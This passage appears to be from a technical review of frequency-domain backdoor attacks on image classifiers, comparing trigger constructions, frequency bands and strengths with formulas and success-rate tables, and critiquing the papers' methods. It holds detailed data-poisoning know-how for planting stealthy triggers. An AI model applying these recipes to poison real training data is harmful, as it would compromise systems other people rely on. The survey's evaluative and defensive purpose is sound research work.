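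Feng and colleagues found that other images could also trigger the backdoor. It fired 83.1% of the time when they mixed in the amplitudes of other everyday photographs from COCO, the source of the original trigger. Everyday photographs have broadly similar amplitude spectra, so mixing any of them into a picture of skin probably has a similar effect. The network seems to have learned to respond to something like the presence of a photograph's low frequencies, rather than to the exact trigger image.

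The trigger became more specific when the training data also included images mixed with other photographs' amplitudes and given their correct labels. The false triggers then worked only 7.2% of the time, while ASR with the real trigger fell by 0.36 points. The trigger generalisation gap went from about 17 points to 92, although the formula, trigger image and strength stayed the same. How far an amplitude trigger generalises depends heavily on which counterexamples are in the training data.

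FIBA's main results use this second kind of training. Feng and colleagues fixed the proportions of clean, poisoned and counterexample images in each training batch, which an attacker who controls only the data can't do. Such an attacker could add the counterexamples to the dataset, but 20% of the images would then be altered, twice the stated poisoning rate of 10%.

Phase can also carry a trigger. *Phase Shift-Based Covert Backdoor Attack Strategy in Deep Neural Networks* describes an attack that shifts high-frequency phases in the colour channels and reaches 99% ASR on GTSRB with 2% of the data poisoned.

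### Keeping only the fine detail of a visible trigger

Rao and colleagues proposed two constructions that use the DCT. Both put the trigger in the high-frequency quadrant, because weaker noise was enough to plant a backdoor there in their training experiments.

The first starts from a visible trigger such as the BadNets patch. Let $Z$ be the DCT of the clean image and $\hat Z$ the DCT of the same image with the patch. The attack keeps the clean coefficients everywhere except in the bottom right quadrant, where it uses the patched ones:

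$$x'=D^{-1}\!\left[Z\odot(1-m)+\hat Z\odot m\right]$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where both indices exceed half the image size and 0 elsewhere, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. Because the transform is linear, the resulting image is the clean image plus the high-frequency part of whatever the patch changed.

How much of the patch survives depends on its pattern. A plain white 3×3 square in the corner of a mid-grey 32×32 image has well under 1% of its energy in that quadrant, and the surviving part changes no pixel by more than about 10 levels. A black-and-white checkerboard of the same size keeps about four fifths of its energy and stays easy to see. Anyone reproducing this result needs to record the patch's pattern as well as its size.

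On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, this filtering lowered the BadNets patch's ASR from 99.99% to 99.82% and raised BA from 94.5% to 94.8%. For IAD's generated triggers, ASR rose from 99.3% to 99.98%. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, filtering left the BadNets ASR at 99.94%, but BA fell from 79.3% to 77.4%, which the paper's text describes as a rise of 0.14 points. On Tiny-ImageNet, a 200-class benchmark, BA fell from 65.3% to 61.2%.

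### Moving a target-class image's low frequencies upwards

The second construction is stranger. For each image to be poisoned, Rao and colleagues pick a random image from the target class and do the following:

1. Take the DCT of the target-class image and cut out its low-frequency corner, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the height and width.
2. Rescale the values in that block to lie between 0 and 1.
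3. Enlarge the block by interpolation until it fills a quadrant.
4. Multiply it by a strength $\rho$ and add it to the carrier's high-frequency quadrant.

The paper writes this as

$$x'=D^{-1}\!\left[Z+\rho\, m\odot\Phi\!\left(Z^{\text{target}}_{\,k_1<\varepsilon N_1,\;k_2<\varepsilon N_2}\right)\right]$$

where $\Phi$ stands for the enlargement. The printed formula omits the rescaling, which appears only in the text.

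Rao and colleagues call the borrowed coefficients low-frequency semantic information about the target class, and they vary the source image to help the network generalise. But the rescaling probably removes most of the differences between source images. If pixels run from 0 to 1, a 32×32 channel of average brightness has a zero-frequency coefficient of about 15. Suppose the other coefficients lie between −4 and 4, mostly near zero. Rescaling turns 15 into 1, zero into 4/19 (about 0.21), and −0.5 and 0.5 into 0.18 and 0.24. Nearly the whole block is then close to one positive value, whichever image it came from.

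Adding the same positive amount to every coefficient in the high-frequency quadrant produces waves that reinforce one another near the top left corner of the image and mostly cancel elsewhere. For a 32×32 image, a 3×3 square of pixels in that corner receives about three quarters of the trigger's energy. Rao and colleagues noticed artefacts in the upper left corner at high strengths and attributed them to the nature of the DCT. This trigger may therefore be largely a faint corner patch with alternating signs. Replacing the target-class block with a flat block of the same average value would test this. If ASR stayed the same, the target-class content would be contributing little to the attack.

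The table gives their CIFAR-10 results at each strength, as ranges over four values of $\varepsilon$ from 1/8 to 1/2.

| Strength $\rho$ | BA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 81.2–82.5 | 98.2–99.4 |
| 0.20 | 94.4–94.6 | 99.9–100 |
| 0.30 | 94.5–96.6 | 99.9–100 |
| 0.40 | 94.5–94.7 | 99.97–100 |
| 0.50 | 94.6–94.8 | 100 |

The weakest trigger, $\rho=0.10$, lowers BA the most. The drop is about 12 points at all four block sizes, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. ASR is nearly perfect at this setting, so an evaluator who looked only at ASR would miss the drop. The network may be unable to distinguish so faint a trigger from natural fine detail, and therefore send some clean images to the target class. If so, misclassified clean images should be assigned disproportionately to that class.

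The 96.6% BA at $\rho=0.30$ is an outlier from a single block size, $\varepsilon=1/4$. The paper presents it as a gain of 2.06 points, but the neighbouring settings all give about 94.5%, so it probably isn't a benefit of the backdoor.

Rao and colleagues chose three pairs of strength and block size for wider tests: 0.3 with 1/4, 0.4 with 1/3 and 0.5 with 1/3. These settings gave an ASR of at least 99.98% on CIFAR-10, MNIST and CelebA with ResNet-18, VGG-16 and MobileNetV2, a small CNN designed for phones. Poisoning 2% of CIFAR-10 was enough for an ASR of 99.96%. The paper's CelebA figures for this attack are identical to two decimal places under ResNet-18 and VGG-16, so the nine combinations of network and dataset may be only eight independent results.

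The scale of $\rho$ is also uncertain, because the paper prints the DCT with the same faulty weights as FTrojan's supplement and $\rho$ can't be interpreted without the pixel range. On a 0-to-255 scale, a strength of 0.4 would change the affected pixels by a few levels at most, even if every value in the block were 1. The visible artefacts therefore suggest that the experiments used pixels scaled to about 0 to 1.

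### Chaining several transforms

Later designs apply more than one transform to the image, mainly to reduce visible and spectral traces. DUBA, introduced in *A Dual Stealthy Backdoor* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), uses three. The first is a wavelet transform, which splits an image into a half-size coarse copy and three sets of local detail (horizontal, vertical and diagonal). Applying it again to the coarse copy gives an even coarser level.

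- **Wavelet step.** Split the carrier three times, and mix detail from a fixed trigger image into the second and third levels.
- **Fourier step.** Combine the phase of the result with the carrier's original amplitude, which is the reverse of FIBA.
- **Cosine step.** Apply the DCT twice to this image and to the carrier, and average the two with weight $\lambda=0.7$ on the way back through each inverse.
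- **Masking.** Remove the trigger at random pixels and wherever the carrier is nearly black or white.

After the Fourier step, a plot of Fourier amplitude shows no trigger, because the amplitude is the carrier's own. Gao and colleagues still saw faint lines in the pictures, and a DCT-based detector caught about 65% of the pictures. They added the cosine step to fix this, and detection fell to about 50%.

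The cosine step is simpler than it looks. Gao and colleagues point out that averaging two images after one DCT is the same as averaging their pixels, and they use two DCTs to get a deeper fusion. But two linear transforms in a row are still linear. Working through their equations gives

$$x'=\lambda^2 x_p+(1-\lambda^2)\,x$$

where $x_p$ is the image after the Fourier step. With $\lambda=0.7$, this fades the trigger to 49% of its strength, and no DCT is necessary. A fade of that size improves PSNR by 6.2 dB for any trigger, before rounding and clipping.

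On CIFAR-10, Gao and colleagues report a PSNR of 38.0 dB and an SSIM of 0.977 for DUBA, against 29.5 dB and 0.962 for FIBA. The fade alone would account for about 6.2 dB of the 8.5 dB gain in PSNR. Stronger fading lowered ASR on CIFAR-10 from 99.98% at $\lambda=0.7$ to 52.4% at $\lambda=0.2$, where only 4% of the trigger's strength remains.

The printed wavelet formula multiplies the carrier's detail by $\alpha$ and the trigger's by $1-\alpha$, so a larger $\alpha$ weakens the trigger, but the text says that it strengthens it. This matters for reproducing the attack, because Gao and colleagues use 0.4 in training and 0.6 at test time and describe this as training on weak triggers and attacking with strong ones. Under the printed formula, those values would do the opposite. Reproductions also need care with the baseline scores, some of which differ between the 2023 preprint and the 2024 conference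 paper. For BadNets on ImageNet, PSNR is 25.1 dB in one and 35.1 dB in the other.

A dual-transform design from 2025 applies a DCT to the colour channels, then a wavelet transform to the high-frequency part, and adds the trigger image's diagonal detail to the result. Because both transforms are linear, this adds the same pattern to every carrier, as FTrojan does, unless a further step rescales the carrier's own detail.

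*3S-Attack* (Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues, 2025) uses only the DCT but chooses its frequencies using a trained model. The attacker trains a preliminary classifier and weights an image from the target class using Grad-CAM, which maps the regions of an image that influence its classification. The trigger consists of the frequencies whose coefficients hardly change under this weighting, along with their values in the unweighted image. The attack then moves each carrier's coefficients at those frequencies part of the way towards the stored values, and caps the change to any pixel. To select the frequencies, the paper requires a small absolute difference in one place and a high percentage similarity in another. These two rules can select quite different frequencies, because a tiny coefficient almost always meets the first.

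On CIFAR-10, 3S had an ASR of 89.3%, a PSNR of 35.7 dB and an SSIM of 0.969. Yin and colleagues report 65.9% and 15.5 dB for FIBA on the same dataset, far below the 99.3% and 29.5 dB that Gao and colleagues measured. Yin and colleagues can't have used FIBA's usual setting of $\alpha=0.15$, because the root-mean-square change then can't exceed 15% of the brightness range and the PSNR can't fall below 16.5 dB. They describe FIBA as replacing the central frequencies, which suggests that they swapped the amplitudes completely or almost completely. Their comparison is therefore weak evidence on whether 3S improves on FIBA as published.

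### What the poisoned images have in common

A network can learn only from what recurs across the poisoned images. What recurs varies more between constructions than their choice of transform suggests.

| Construction | Varies with the carrier or source image | Stays constant |
|---|---|---|
| FTrojan | Nothing, apart from rounding and clipping | The whole pixel pattern |
| FIBA | Where the added waves have their crests | The amplitudes and average colours towards which carriers move |
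| Filtered BadNets patch | The patch's contrast with the pixels it covers | The position and fine detail of the patch |
| Target-class coefficients | Small differences between source images | A positive offset at high frequencies, strongest near one corner in pixels |
| DUBA | The strength of the added detail | The layout of the trigger image's edges |
| 3S | How far each coefficient moves | The chosen frequencies and their stored values |

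An evaluator can measure this before training anything. For each of several hundred carriers, subtract the clean image from the triggered one to get a difference image $\Delta$, and compute

$$R=\frac{\lVert\overline{\Delta}\rVert^2}{\overline{\lVert\Delta\rVert^2}}$$

where the bars are averages over carriers. $R$ is 1 if every carrier receives the same pattern and close to 0 if the patterns have nothing in common pixel by pixel. FTrojan should score almost 1. FIBA should score much lower once the evaluator has subtracted each difference image's own average colour, because its waves fall in different places. A high score for the target-class construction would mean that its changing source images hardly change the trigger, and that a network could learn it as an ordinary fixed pattern.

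## Choosing the frequency band and the strength

Designers disagree about which frequencies to use for a trigger. Rao and colleagues prefer high frequencies because a weaker trigger works there. Qiao and colleagues prefer low ones because filters and compression mostly remove high frequencies, and because the strong low-frequency content of a photograph can hide a small change.

Part of the conflict arises because an attacker wants a trigger that the network learns easily, that people don't notice and that survives image processing, and no band is best for all three. The rest arises because papers measure strength differently. Some report the change to each coefficient, others the total energy or the largest change to any pixel, and these measures can rank the same triggers differently. PSNR can't be used to tell which band is less visible, because the DCT conserves energy, so a change of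 a given total energy has the same PSNR at every frequency. Visibility also depends on how people view the image, since texture that nobody sees in a 32×32 thumbnail may be obvious when someone enlarges it.

### Random noise at high and low frequencies

Rao and colleagues compared the bands by using random noise as the trigger. They added it to the DCT spectrum $Z$ of each poisoned image, in either a low or a high band, and trained networks at several strengths:

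$$x'=D^{-1}\left[Z+\rho\,n\odot m\right]$$

The entries of $n$ lie between −1 and 1, the mask $m$ is 1 inside the chosen band and 0 outside it, and $\rho$ is the strength. A strength of 0.06 was enough for a high ASR in the high band, but the attack needed 0.8 in the low band and still had a lower ASR.

These strengths apply to single coefficients, and the bands contain different numbers of them, so total energy is a fairer comparison. It depends on where the bands begin, which the paper doesn't state for this test. The authors used a cut-off of one third in a related experiment. Assuming the same cut-off and 32×32 images, the low band has $11\times11=121$ coefficients, with both indices from 0 to 10. The high band has $21\times21=441$, with both indices from 11 to 31. Energy is proportional to the number of coefficients times $\rho^2$, so the ratio of low to high is

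$$\frac{121\times0.8^2}{441\times0.06^2}=\frac{77.4}{1.59}\approx49$$

The low-frequency noise therefore carried about 49 times as much energy and still worked less well. The exact ratio depends on the assumed cut-off, but the low-frequency noise has more energy whenever the low band is at least three coefficients wide.

With this cut-off, the masks also leave out 462 of the 1,024 coefficients, because these have one low index and one high index and so belong to neither band. The coefficients for fine vertical stripes are an example. The test therefore compares only two corners of the spectrum.

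Rao and colleagues explain the difference through the labels. Low frequencies carry most of what people use to label an image, so they are strongly tied to the original label, and a trigger there has to compete with that tie. A simpler explanation is that a signal is easier to detect where natural images vary less. Suppose the trigger changes coefficient $k$ by $\delta_k$, and that this coefficient has variance $\sigma_k^2$ across ordinary images. If the coefficients are uncorrelated, the best linear detector separates triggered from clean images according to

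$$d^2=\sum_k\frac{\delta_k^2}{\sigma_k^2}$$

A change of 1 stands out in a coefficient that normally varies by 0.5, but not in one that varies by 20.

The noise test allows a rough check. If variance falls as $1/f^2$, with $f^2=u^2+v^2$, then noise of equal strength gives a $d^2$ about 50 times as large in the high band as in the low one. Low-frequency noise would have to be about 7 times as strong to be equally detectable, or 0.42 against 0.06 for high-frequency noise. The experiment used low-frequency noise at 0.8, and it was still less detectable. Natural variation therefore predicts the direction of the gap but not its full size.

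### A trigger derived from image statistics

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, built a trigger from the same idea. They worked in the clean-label setting and looked for the fixed pattern $\delta$ that maximises

$$\delta^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\delta$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of clean images. For uncorrelated coefficients, this is the $d^2$ above. Estimating $\Sigma$ takes a lot of data, so they restricted the trigger to brightness and replaced $\Sigma^{-1}$ with a simple model in which neighbouring pixels tend to be alike. For a pattern $g$ with values between −1 and 1, the quantity to maximise becomes

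$$\lambda\sum_{\text{neighbours }i,j}(g_i-g_j)^2+\beta\sum_i g_i^2$$

Each squared difference reaches its maximum of 4 when two neighbouring pixels have opposite extreme values. A checkerboard with one-pixel squares achieves this for every neighbouring pair, so it is the best pattern for any positive $\lambda$ and $\beta$. In the DCT of a 32×32 image, about two thirds of the checkerboard's energy is in the highest-frequency coefficient, (31,31), which FTrojan also changes.

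This pattern was compared with seven others in ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10. Each attack poisoned 20 of the 50,000 training images and changed no pixel by more than 10 levels out of 255.

| Pattern | ASR (%) |
|---|---|
| One-pixel checkerboard | 95.7 |
| Best brightness pattern, using covariance estimated from CIFAR-10 | 93.5 |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 84.0 |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 58.4 |
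| Checkerboard of 2×2 squares | 33.9 |
| Best colour pattern, using covariance estimated from CIFAR-10 | 10.2 |
| Random black-and-white noise | 4.2 |
| Random colour noise | 0.6 |

Doubling the width of the squares, which halves the frequency, cut the ASR from 95.7% to 33.9% at the same energy. This is good evidence that high frequencies are easier to learn when poisoned images are scarce. It fits FTrojan's clean-label results, where the highest-frequency coefficient alone did far better than the middle-frequency one.

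Detectability can't be the whole explanation, though. The stripes, the 2×2 checkerboard and the black-and-white noise all score about half as much as the one-pixel checkerboard under the simple model, because about half of their neighbouring pairs differ. Yet their ASRs range from 4% to 84%. This is probably because a CNN applies the same small filters everywhere, so one filter can respond to a regular pattern across the whole image, while random noise looks different at every position. That doesn't explain why vertical stripes had an ASR 26 points higher than horizontal ones.

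The colour pattern is a more serious problem for the theory. The optimiser had more freedom than in the brightness-only case, so it should have found a pattern with at least as high a score, but the attack success rate was 10.2%. Yang and colleagues suggest that directions in which colours rarely vary may not give the network a stable cue. FTrojan shows that networks can learn a colour trigger, but it used a regular pattern, false labels and many more poisoned images.

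The one-pixel checkerboard distorts images more than FTrojan does, and blurring can defeat it. Moving every pixel by 10 levels gives a PSNR of 28.1 dB before clipping, against about 41 dB for FTrojan. Blurring the test images with a Gaussian filter of width 1 or more reduced the checkerboard's ASR on CIFAR-10 to nearly zero. With 2×2 squares and 100 poisoned images instead of 20, the attack kept an ASR of 51% to 71% under the same blur. Since both the pattern and the number of poisoned images changed, the experiment doesn't isolate the benefit of a lower frequency.

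### Smooth triggers

Zeng and colleagues had a different reason for avoiding high frequencies: the traces there had made earlier triggers easy for their detector to find. They therefore looked for smooth triggers, which contain little high-frequency content, and set up the search as a problem with two levels:

$$\min_{r}\ \sum_i L\big(M(x_i+\lambda r),\,y_t;\,\theta_r\big),\qquad r=\delta*g$$

$$\theta_r=\arg\min_{\theta}\Big[\sum_i L(x_i,y_i;\theta)+\sum_j L\big(M(x_j+\lambda r),\,y_t;\theta\big)\Big]$$

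Here $L$ is the classification loss, $y_t$ is the target class, $\lambda$ sets the trigger's strength, and $r$ is a pattern $\delta$ after a low-pass filter $g$ has removed its fine detail. $M$ rescales the image to values between 0 and 1. The lower level trains a network, $\theta_r$, on data poisoned with the trigger. The upper level chooses the trigger that works best on the resulting network.

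An exact solution would mean training a new network for every candidate trigger. Zeng and colleagues use a shortcut:

1. Start with a blank trigger, a random target class and a classifier trained on clean data.
2. For each image that the current trigger doesn't send to the target class, compute the change in pixels that would most quickly reduce the loss for that class.
3. Low-pass filter this change, add it to the trigger and filter the whole trigger again.
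4. After going through the images, measure the classifier's error rate on a triggered sample. Make the most common wrong label the new target class.
5. Keep the best trigger so far, and repeat until the error rate reaches a chosen level.

This procedure finds a smooth pattern that already misleads a clean classifier, and relies on such a pattern being easy for a network to learn as a trigger. It never trains a poisoned network, so it doesn't solve the lower-level problem.

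On CIFAR-10, with 10% of the data poisoned, the optimised trigger had an ASR of 97.25% and a BA of 84.5%, compared with a BA of 85.5% for the clean model. Five naive smooth triggers, made by low-pass filtering random patches and ordinary photographs, had an average ASR of 75.54%, and BA fell to 76.3%. On the German traffic signs, the optimised trigger had an ASR of 97.9%, with almost no loss of accuracy.

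The naive triggers' low BA fits the detection argument. A smooth pattern chosen without regard to the network may resemble ordinary shading, so the network also classifies some clean images as the target class. The optimised trigger shows that a low-frequency pattern can avoid this problem. ASR reached about 95% within one epoch (one pass through the training data), while training accuracy was still below 30%.

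Two gaps weaken the comparison. The paper does not report the strength of either kind of trigger, so the optimised one may simply be stronger. It also does not test the optimised trigger on a clean model, although the search selects patterns that fool one. Some of the 97.25% may therefore come from the trigger fooling the model as it would without a backdoor.

The rescaling step matters when reproducing the attack. If $M$ rescales each image separately, it stretches the contrast of every image that doesn't already span the full range, even when the trigger is blank. The network could then learn the stretched contrast as a second, accidental trigger. The zero-strength check recommended for FTrojan would reveal this. The printed algorithm also uses $\lambda r$ to select the images to work on but plain $r$ to measure the error rate, so the strength may differ between the two steps.

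### Frequencies to which a clean network is sensitive

Hammoud and Ghanem (2022), in *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain*, choose frequencies by measuring how sensitive a clean network is to each one. They train a classifier normally, then add a faint wave of a single Fourier frequency, with a random sign, to a batch of images and record the classifier's error rate. Repeating this for every frequency, with the same wave energy each time, produces a sensitivity map. A 32×32 image needs 514 tests and a 224×224 image needs 25,090, since each wave usually accounts for two Fourier coefficients.

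The attack selects the $k$ frequencies with the highest error rates and overwrites their coefficients with fixed values, using a different value for each colour channel:

$$x'=F^{-1}\left[F(x)\odot(1-m)+a\right]$$

The mask $m$ marks the selected frequencies, and $a$ holds their new values. Because the attack replaces coefficients rather than adding to them, the change to the pixels depends on the carrier. The mask should include both coefficients of each wave. If it includes only one and the code keeps the real part of the result, the change to that wave is half as large as intended.

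For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate rose from 1.5% with 0.1% of the data poisoned to 72.3% with 0.2% and 99.4% with 1%. The threat model gives the attacker more power than FTrojan's does, because the attacker knows the architecture, has the training data and trains the network for the victim.

To test whether the map matters, Hammoud and Ghanem also tried random frequencies and the least sensitive ones on ImageNet.

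| Frequencies changed | PSNR (dB) | ASR (%), 1% poisoned | ASR (%), 2% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most sensitive | 47.3 | 87.7 | 98.0 |
| Random, first selection | 47.6 | 53.9 | 60.5 |
| Random, second selection | 46.6 | 56.9 | 66.1 |
| Least sensitive, weaker trigger | 51.2 | 22.6 | 56.0 |
| Least sensitive, stronger trigger | 31.2 | 0.3 | 92.8 |

The comparison with random frequencies is fairly convincing, because the most sensitive frequencies score more than 30 points higher at nearly the same PSNR. The results for the least sensitive frequencies are harder to interpret. The stronger trigger has 100 times the energy of the weaker one, yet it did worse with 1% of the data poisoned and much better with 2%. That looks like variation between training runs, and the table appears to give single runs.

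Hammoud and Ghanem say that the most sensitive frequencies work because the network relies on them to classify images. Rao and colleagues give almost the opposite explanation, that triggers are harder to learn at frequencies strongly tied to the labels. But sensitivity to a wave of fixed size doesn't prove reliance, because the same wave is a larger disturbance, relative to what the network normally sees, at frequencies where photographs have little energy. Hammoud and Ghanem note that their random and least sensitive selections contain low frequencies, which suggests that the most sensitive ones are higher. Differences in how much photographs naturally vary at each frequency could then account for both findings.

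### Searching the low frequencies

Qiao and colleagues wanted a trigger that would survive image processing, so they searched only the lowest 18.3% of the DCT spectrum. If that region is square, its indices run from 0 to about 13 on a 32×32 image, close to FTrojan's "middle" frequency at (15,15). Part of the disagreement between papers about low and middle frequencies may come from different definitions of the two bands.

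The paper's trigger changes three coefficients per channel. For each candidate trigger, the attacker poisons some data, briefly continues training a partly trained classifier on it, and adds the resulting loss to a penalty for the trigger's size. The best candidate has the smallest total. The printed algorithm is a random search that draws each candidate at random and keeps the best so far, and its "temperature" only determines how long it runs. The paper calls this simulated annealing, but that method sometimes accepts a worse candidate, more often at the start, to avoid getting stuck, and the printed algorithm has no such rule. The printed comparison also keeps the candidate with the larger total, which must be a sign error.

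A later attack by the same group, which Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *LADDER*, scores each trigger separately on three measures: the loss on a surrogate classifier, the size of the trigger and its distance from zero frequency. Adding these together would require the attacker to decide in advance how much each one matters. LADDER instead keeps a set of ten triggers that represent different compromises:

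- **Variation.** New triggers come from exchanging coefficients between existing ones, or from slightly changing their positions and strengths.
- **Comparison.** One trigger dominates another if it is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The search first keeps the triggers that no other trigger dominates.
- **Preference.** The search fills the remaining places with the triggers closest to values the attacker has chosen, so that it doesn't waste effort on a trigger that is invisible but useless, for example.

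After 20 rounds, the attacker picks the best compromise. With ten new triggers per round and 20 epochs of surrogate training for each, the search takes about 4,200 epochs, compared with 200 for training the victim network, though the search uses only a subset of the data.

Liu and colleagues ran the search separately on the low, middle and high frequencies and on the full spectrum of CIFAR-10 images. All four triggers had an ASR above 99% on unprocessed images. After filtering, compression and brightness changes, the low-frequency trigger averaged 90.2%, and the others averaged 8.3%, 7.3% and 6.9%. The paper reports about 17% to 18% for those three because it includes the unprocessed images in their averages. The middle-frequency trigger was hardly more robust than the high-frequency one, which casts doubt on FTrojan's reason for using a middle frequency.

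Qiao and colleagues found the same pattern. Before processing, the ASR was 99.9% for a low-frequency search and 99.7% for a full-spectrum search. After processing, the ASRs fell to 94.1% and 9.0% respectively. With 5% of the data poisoned and a trigger tuned by search, the choice of band made almost no difference to how well the network learned the trigger. However, both ASRs before processing were so close to 100% that a real difference could have gone undetected. It might appear with fewer poisoned images or weaker triggers.

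Low-frequency triggers need not be strong. On a pixel scale of 0 to 1, LADDER's CIFAR-10 trigger has a norm (the square root of its total squared change) of 0.318, compared with 0.485 for FTrojan's, so it has less than half the energy (the squared norm). Rao and colleagues' low-frequency noise at strength 0.8 worked less well, although its norm was about 8.8 if they used the same pixel scale.

That is hard to explain by frequency alone. One possibility is that their code drew new noise for every image. The noise is fixed according to the text, but the formula calls a random function. The poisoned images would then share extra energy in one band but no common pattern, and extra energy is hard to detect where images already vary a lot. An evaluator repeating the test should draw the noise once, save it, and use the same array for training and testing.

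### How strong a trigger has to be

The strength needed depends on how many coefficients the attacker changes. On German traffic signs, with each change capped at 0.1 on the 0-to-1 pixel scale, Qiao and colleagues raised the attack success rate (ASR) from 77% to 92.8% by changing four coefficients instead of one. With a cap of 1, a single coefficient was enough for nearly 100%. With a cap of 0.01, ASR fell below 20%.

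Rounding may explain the last result, as it may for very weak FTrojan triggers. On a 32×32 image, changing one coefficient by 0.01 changes each pixel by at most about 0.16 brightness levels.

As with Blend, a stronger trigger at test time can make up for a faint one in training. When Yang and colleagues poisoned CIFAR-10 with a checkerboard of 4 levels, ASR was 37.5% at the same strength but 95.9% when they tested with 10 levels. A low ASR at the training strength therefore doesn't rule out a backdoor, and an evaluator should report ASR at both strengths.

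| Band | Benefits | Costs | Supporting experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Best survival after image processing; little high-frequency trace | Arbitrary patterns work poorly, so the attacker usually needs a search | Zeng and colleagues: 97.3% ASR for an optimised trigger, 75.5% for naive ones. Liu and colleagues: 90.2% after processing |
| Middle | Easy to learn with false labels | Little more robust than high frequencies; weaker without false labels | Liu and colleagues: 99.5% before processing, 8.3% after. FTrojan's middle coefficient alone: 99.9% with false labels, 53.3% without |
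| High | Weak or simple patterns are enough; works with very few poisoned images | Blur and compression remove it; stands out in the spectrum | Rao and colleagues: noise strength of 0.06 sufficient. Yang and colleagues: 95.7% with 20 poisoned images. Liu and colleagues: 7.3% after processing |
| Chosen from a sensitivity map | Higher ASR than random frequencies at similar PSNR | Attacker must train a clean network first; the published attack also controls the victim's training | Hammoud and Ghanem: 87.7% against 53.9% and 56.9% for random frequencies |

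## Finding out what the network has learned

The frequency band and strength of a trigger affect how easily a network learns it, but they don't determine what the network learns. If the network has memorised one exact pattern of pixels, it should ignore other patterns, but if it has learned to react to extra energy at certain frequencies, it might respond to many patterns the attacker never used.

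### The spectral-memory thesis

Rao and colleagues argue for something close to the second possibility. Most labels in a photograph collection depend on broad shapes and colours, which are low-frequency content, so a network first learns to classify clean images from these and picks up fine detail later. In poisoned images, such as frogs, ships and trucks that an attacker has labelled "cat", the content doesn't support the label, and there are too few such images to memorise one by one. But the trigger changes all their spectra in a similar way, so the network memorises how that change is distributed over frequencies and associates it with the target class.

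In its strongest form, the thesis implies that any trigger with the right frequency distribution should work, whatever it looks like in pixels. Rao and colleagues accept this, writing that a backdoor can succeed "even if the triggers are diverse or not fixed". They suggest that an attacker could poison the data with an invisible trigger and later use a physical object with the same frequency distribution. The thesis would also explain why IAD and ISSBA work, since both make a different trigger for each image.

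However, the word "distribution" does not specify whether the network also memorises the signs of the DCT coefficients (or the phases of the Fourier coefficients). If it does, the thesis adds very little, because the DCT is reversible and a complete list of signed coefficients contains the same information as the pixel pattern. The thesis is informative only if the network's response does not depend on some of this information, for example if it responds to the strength of certain waves wherever their crests lie.

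### What networks learn first from photographs

Rao and colleagues started from an experiment in *High-frequency Component Helps Explain the Generalization of Convolutional Neural Networks* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2019). Wang, Wu and colleagues trained one ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with correct labels and another with randomly shuffled labels. During training, they measured how well each network classified low-pass filtered copies of its own training images. The strictest filter kept only about 50 of the 1,024 Fourier frequencies.

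After one epoch, the network trained on correct labels classified around 40% of these very blurred copies correctly. The network trained on shuffled labels learned almost nothing from them, and it needed 300 epochs instead of 100 to reach a similar training accuracy. Wang, Wu and colleagues concluded that a network normally relies more on low frequencies because they predict the labels best. Shuffling removes that advantage, so the network uses low and high frequencies equally.

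Networks trained only on low frequencies and tested on ordinary images scored between 61.7% and 77.1%, depending on the filter. Networks trained only on high frequencies scored between 9.2% and 20.0% on the same test, although they fitted their training images almost as well. The high-frequency scores probably understate how useful fine detail is, because the test images were full of low-frequency content that those networks had never seen. In other examples, a normally trained network classified an image correctly from its high frequencies alone but incorrectly from its low frequencies alone.

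Rao and colleagues extend the idea of equal treatment to poisoned images, arguing that their labels are also unrelated to their content. But shuffling gives every image in the dataset a random label, whereas poisoned images are a small minority and all have the same label. The network still learns from thousands of clean frog images that froglike shapes mean "frog", so the low frequencies of a poisoned frog image point strongly to "frog" instead of the label it was given.

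Rao and colleagues rely on this to explain why low-frequency noise makes a poor trigger. They say that low frequencies are strongly tied to the original label. If one band is so much more resistant to triggers, a network seems unlikely to treat the two bands equally in poisoned images. But the thesis doesn't require equal treatment, only that the trigger be the most useful thing the poisoned images share.

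### Two meanings of "frequency"

For mathematical support, Rao and colleagues cite a proof of the frequency principle, according to which neural networks fit low frequencies before high ones. This principle is about a different kind of frequency. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Frequency Principle*, define the two as follows:

- Image frequency describes how quickly brightness changes from one pixel to the next within a picture. A sharp edge contains high image frequencies.
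- Response frequency describes how quickly the network's output changes as its input changes. If a tiny change to an image can flip the predicted class, the function that the network has learned contains high response frequencies.

The frequency principle is about response frequency only. In the simplest example from Xu and colleagues, a network learning the function $\sin(x)+\sin(2x)$ produces something close to $\sin(x)$ early in training and adds the faster wave later. For real images, they split the labels into a smooth part and a remainder. The smooth part for each image is a weighted average of the labels of all images, in which closer images count for more:

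$$y_i^{\text{low}}=\frac{\sum_j y_j\,e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\delta}}{\sum_j e^{-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\delta}},\qquad y_i^{\text{high}}=y_i-y_i^{\text{low}}$$

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, the networks learned the smooth part faster. *The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) proves a similar result for shallow, extremely wide networks trained by regression.

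None of this implies that networks learn the low frequencies of images first. He, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Combating Frequency Simplicity-biased Learning for Domain Generalization*, note that researchers often confuse the two meanings. Which image frequencies a network learns first, they explain, depends on the dataset. They use a formula from earlier work for how a learned filter $r$ becomes sensitive to image frequency $j$ during training:

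$$\frac{d\,|(Qr)_j|^2}{dt}=c\,|(Qr)_j|^2\,|(Q\phi^{\alpha})_j|\,(s_\alpha-a_\alpha)$$

Here $Q$ is the Fourier transform and $c$ is a constant. One finds $\phi^\alpha$ by averaging the images in each class and extracting the main patterns from these averages. The number $s_\alpha$ measures how strong a pattern is in the data, and $a_\alpha$ measures how much of it the network has learned. Sensitivity therefore grows fastest at the frequencies that dominate the class averages. These are usually low in photographs, but they could be high in a dataset with different statistics.

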